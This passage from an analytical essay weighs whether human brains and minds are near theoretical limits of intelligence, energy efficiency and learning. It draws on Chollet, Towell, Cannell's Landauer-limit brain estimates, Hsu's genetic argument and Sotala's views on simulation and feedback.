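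A ratio like this can have a bound. In a game of twenty questions, each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so finding one object among 1,024 equally likely ones takes at least ten questions on average, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A player who averages 11 can improve by at most one question, however intelligent they become.

The general version is Solomonoff induction. *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, by Alex Towell, takes it as the optimum in Chollet's argument. This ideal learner considers every rule that a computer program could express. If the shortest program for a rule is L bits long, the rule starts with a weight of about 2^(−L), so a 10-bit rule starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. The learner then drops every rule that conflicts with the data. No computer can fully carry this out, but it gives a standard for judging real learners.

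### What would place people near the bound?

Chollet asserts in his posts that people are close to the bound, but he doesn't measure the distance. Towell accepts this part of the claim and cites ARC, a set of puzzles by Chollet in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. People score about 85%, and Towell reports that AI systems score much lower. But in a 2025 post quoted by Simon Willison, Chollet calls the first version of ARC the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible. Doing well on an easy test is weak evidence that people are near the optimum, and the 15% they miss is evidence that they aren't, unless those puzzles are ambiguous.

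People also learn from far less text than machines do. *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person who takes in 2,000 words an hour meets about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while the leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as much. People are well ahead of machines on this measure, but they may still be far from the best possible learner. The comparison also leaves out everything a child sees and touches, and the head start that evolution gives an infant's brain. Chollet's measure has to correct for that head start, but nobody knows how to quantify what half a billion years of nervous system evolution contributed.

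A better test would compare people with a calculated optimum. Researchers could invent a family of rules, compute the best possible chance of identifying the right one after each example, and count how many extra examples people need. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for AI models built on related principles, which uses the mathematics of randomness and optimal inference instead of human-centred questions. If people came close to the optimum on many unfamiliar families of rules, Chollet would have a strong case.

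People would probably do well on some families of problems and badly on others. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) observes that people are good at seeing the shortest path that meets some conditions but terrible at finding the longest. For a computer that checks every path, the two are equally easy. In daily life, people often have reason to look for short routes but almost never for long ones. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether human intelligence is general at all.

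A year earlier, Smith had suggested a narrower version of Chollet's view, that people may be close to the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as finding patterns in sparse data and putting them into words. That would explain why talking to a great mathematician about films is much like talking to any other bright person. This claim is more defensible than Chollet's, but it leaves much room for improvement everywhere else.

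### Towell's objection

Towell argues that people can be excellent at learning from few examples but poor at other kinds of thinking. He starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method is best on every possible problem. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Towell thinks this limit forces them to simplify, which works for keeping track of a small group or planning a few steps with a tool, but not for problems in which hundreds of variables interact.

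The theorem is weaker support than Towell suggests. It concerns all possible problems, and most of those have no pattern. A method could be nearly the best on every problem that matters in the real world without contradicting the theorem.

Towell's point about working memory is stronger. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to consider them a few at a time. Suppose ten switches, each set at random, control a lamp that is on whenever an odd number of them are up. Knowing the positions of any nine switches doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, so someone who studied only smaller groups of switches would never find the rule. But once somebody has guessed it, anyone can apply it by counting the switches that are up, one by one. External tools are therefore a good substitute for working memory when people know the method, but a poorer one when they have to discover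 it.

Towell's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how all its parts interact, and people failed to solve the problem for decades, even with supercomputers. But AlphaFold learned from a large archive of shapes that scientists had worked out by experiment. It is far better than people at this task, but that doesn't mean it gains more skill than they do from the same experience.

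The same is true of games. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, points out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player of Go and chess, surpassed people only after playing far more games than anyone could in a lifetime. The engines' victories therefore do not refute Chollet. However, people could be at the very top of Chollet's scale and still be easy to beat, because an opponent that learns less from each game can win by training on a million times as many.

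Rejecting the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single scale doesn't settle how much better a machine could become. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it is not, but hold that there are levels AI has not reached. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with surprising errors that few people would make. KataGo's trouble with rings is a good example.

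### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Cannell's argument is about hardware. Erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. This is the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Before the erasure a bit can be in either of two states, and afterwards it is always in the same one. Physics does not let the lost information vanish, so it has to pass into the surroundings as heat. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists often use a smaller unit, the electronvolt (eV), in which this is 0.0185 eV.

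The brain seems to use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for computation. Cannell estimates that it uses about 10 watts (20 is a more usual figure) and performs perhaps 10¹⁴ operations a second at the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. At that rate, each operation uses 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 34 million times the minimum for one bit. Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows, noting that nerve fibres must pump thousands of ions before they can fire again.

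### Cannell's estimate

Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency*, argues that a brain of this size could not save much of that energy:

1. A switch that uses only the minimum energy is wrong half the time. At 0.1 eV the error rate is about 1%, and a really reliable bit takes about 1 eV, some 50 times the minimum.
2. Synapses pass on signals of varying strength, so Cannell treats each operation as a multiplication with up to 8 bits of precision, or 256 levels. The signal consists of N charged particles, and random noise changes their number by roughly √N. Telling 256 levels apart therefore takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000, which at roughly 0.1 eV each gives 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.
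3. Sending a bit along a wire or nerve fibre costs about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre. Cannell assumes that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. With around a million kilometres of fibre (10¹⁸ nanometres), the wiring needs about 1 watt.
4. Together, synapses and wiring need 1 to 2 watts, and the brain uses about 10. It is therefore within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

Cannell adds that a smaller brain would need less wiring, so the human brain may be a few orders of magnitude further from the limit if the machine can be any size.

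### The disputed steps

LessWrong writer DaemonicSigil (2023) replies in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that the laws of physics require none of this extra energy use. A device can use 1 eV to hold a bit reliably and recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, so only kT ln 2 turns into heat. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV for the analogue method. Moving a bit also requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

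Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which turn all of a bit's energy into heat, as the brain does. Reversible computers, which recover this energy, may never be practical at room temperature, and he says almost nobody is working on them. He accepted that he should state the restriction to conventional computers more consistently.

DaemonicSigil is right about the thermodynamics, but the figure of 0.32 eV is unrealistic for an ordinary chip. It covers only the two input numbers, and a normal multiplier also discards many intermediate results. If we grant Cannell's restriction, we are left with an estimate of what engineers can build, which is much less secure than a law of physics because a new material or circuit design could change it.

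Two physicists interviewed by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, doubted that the brain is near the bare Landauer limit. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* reports that Riedel thinks it very unlikely. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, Wolpert notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre, though he considers some other processes in cells very efficient. Cannell's claim is narrower than the one they doubted, so their doubts don't refute it.

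### Efficient hardware, inefficient methods

Even if every synapse were perfectly efficient, the brain might use far more operations than a task requires. Suppose a person takes two minutes to multiply two six-digit numbers on paper. At 20 watts, the brain uses 2,400 joules in that time. A computer chip does the same multiplication with less than a billionth of a joule, so the person uses over two trillion times as much energy. The brain is much better suited to recognising faces than to arithmetic, but the example shows that the energy needed for one operation is a poor guide to the energy needed for a whole task.

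Cannell's analysis explicitly leaves out how well the brain's learned methods suit important tasks. He thinks the brain's software is reasonably efficient too, citing his early prediction that brain-like neural networks would succeed as they grew, but he calls this argument "softer and less quantitative". An Open Philanthropy report on the brain's computing power warns that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's.

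Efficiency per watt also doesn't limit what a machine can do if it can draw more power. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. If its hardware were 10,000 times less efficient than the brain, it could still do the work of 500 brains. A data centre can also add memory. Cannell calculates that one graphics chip from 2021 has enough processing power for a brain-sized network but less than a thousandth of the memory. About 1,000 such chips could hold the network and run 1,000 copies of it at once, though they would use much more energy than 1,000 brains. More copies don't automatically make a better mind, just as extra search gives a chess engine diminishing gains, but the copies could divide up a problem and share what each one learned.

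Cannell accepts much of this. He was arguing against a scenario in which an AI makes itself vastly more intelligent within hours or days, and he denies claiming that the brain is perfectly optimised for intelligence. His estimate is mainly relevant to how quickly machines could surpass people, and much less to how far ahead they could eventually get.

### Why brains stopped growing

An adult's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. A brain 10% larger would need about 2 more watts, or 41 kilocalories a day, which is less than half a banana. Most people today could easily eat that much more, but a forager's child in a famine might not have survived the extra demand. Bigger heads also made childbirth more dangerous. Natural selection stops enlarging brains when further growth reduces the number of surviving offspring, and in the past that point depended on food and childbirth.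 Selection might therefore have stopped even if a larger brain would have let people think much better.

Brain size alone does not determine intelligence. Cannell reports that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the brain's outer layer, compared with about 20 billion in people.

Evolution could instead have made the parts smaller, but Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals, may already be at or close to their smallest workable size. Signals travel along axons at up to 100 metres a second, over a million times slower than along the wires in a chip, but making the brain's parts faster would produce too much heat. Cannell estimates that a brain running 1,000 times faster would give off about 10 kilowatts inside the skull, as much as several electric kettles. A machine can spread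 out its parts and pump coolant between them.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit.

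But this slow output can't explain why people lose to chess engines. Specifying one of 30 legal moves takes about 5 bits (log₂ 30), which a person can output in half a second. The hard part is finding the right move. Output speed matters much more in an argument. The champion debaters wrote only about 3 bits a second, and the AI lost its lead when researchers slowed it to about the same pace.

### Differences between people

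*My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that the "village idiot" and Einstein are very close together in the space of brain designs. Their brains have the same parts, arranged in the same way, and a chimpanzee could not tell the two people apart. If such small differences in design matter so much, most human brains are clearly below what the design allows, though Einstein's could still have been close to that limit.

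IQ scores can't show whether the most intelligent people are near an upper limit. Test designers rank people and then fit the scores to a bell curve, so the scores would form the same curve even if the people at the top were all close to that limit and barely differed in ability.

The physicist Stephen Hsu made a better argument from genetics in 2014. Suppose 10,000 genetic variants each raise intelligence by the same small amount, and each person has a 50% chance of carrying each one. The average person has 5,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above the average, while the living person with the most variants is probably between 6 and 7 above it. Breeders have used natural variation of this kind to produce chickens several times heavier than their ancestors.

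The figure of 100 standard deviations isn't a serious forecast, because it assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond anything observed. Extending a line through chess ratings to 6,870 makes the same mistake. Heavily bred chickens also tend to have bad legs and hearts, and a brain bred for one ability could have comparable problems. But in this model, a person just 10 standard deviations above average has 5,500 of the variants, only about 200 more than the ablest person alive. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefits stopped within those 200 variants. This is good evidence that biology allows people abler than any who have lived, although it gives no reliable estimate of how much abler.

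### Larger simulations and more patterns

If brains are not at a limit, the next question is which improvements would be useful. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but argues that people need not be close to them. He divides expertise into recognising patterns and using them in mental simulations.

Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. One professor considered inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, and predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less expert people named only two of these factors and ran no simulation. The professor did not foresee that the government would close unproductive factories more slowly than it had promised. A machine could add this factor,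 along with hundreds of others, and rerun the model. It could also investigate several causes at once without losing track of the main question.

Sotala thinks that considering even a few more factors could improve predictions a lot. His evidence is that superforecasters can predict events much further ahead than other people can. They probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others, because they had many questions to answer and some spent only a few hours a day on them. However, they may have done better by choosing or weighing the factors better, in which case considering more factors would not be enough to match them. The Fragile Families Challenge also suggests that extra factors may add little, because models with thousands of variables barely beat one with four. Thirty factors form 435 pairs that might interact, and there may be too little data to learn how they do.

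Sotala emphasises the role of feedback in learning patterns. He reproduces James Shanteau's 1992 list of experts who perform well, such as chess masters, weather forecasters and accountants, and experts who perform badly, such as parole officers, court judges and stockbrokers. Those who perform well mostly face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, whereas an intelligence analyst may never find out.

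People may perform poorly in these jobs because nobody can predict the outcomes, which Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein think is practically true of individual share prices. Or the patterns may exist, but no one person sees enough results to learn them. In that case, a machine trained on the records of a hundred thousand parole decisions might do much better than any parole officer, and human performance would be far below what is possible in work where it now seems limited by chance. Only testing such a machine would show which explanation is right.

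Sotala wrote that a system trained on a large enough library of methods and worked proofs might develop superhuman mathematical intuition, and the results of 2026 bear this out. There is much less evidence for his broader claim that moderately larger simulations could bring drastic gains in the real world.

### Tools and institutions

People today do things that nobody could do 10,000 years ago, with much the same brains. On this view, tools and institutions determine what people can achieve, and the limits of a single brain matter little. Smith gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for chip-making machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody at Zeiss knows everything that goes into making a mirror, because the knowledge consists of many small techniques spread among the employees.

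This supports Chollet's point that people can extend themselves with external aids, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to comparing AI with unaided people. But machines can also use tools and work in organisations. They can also avoid a limit that Smith sees in human teams, whose members must put what they know into words before others can use it. He suggests recording everything that workers in a factory do and having an AI look for improvements across all of it. The AI would need to handle far more data at once than a person can, but it would not need to be more intelligent.

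Smith thinks some patterns in nature may be too complicated for people to state but still regular enough for a machine to exploit. He points to language, where researchers spent decades looking for simple rules and made little progress before language models learned to use it fluently from examples. No one knows whether economies or plasmas have similar patterns. If they do, people might never find them, even with larger teams and better notebooks.
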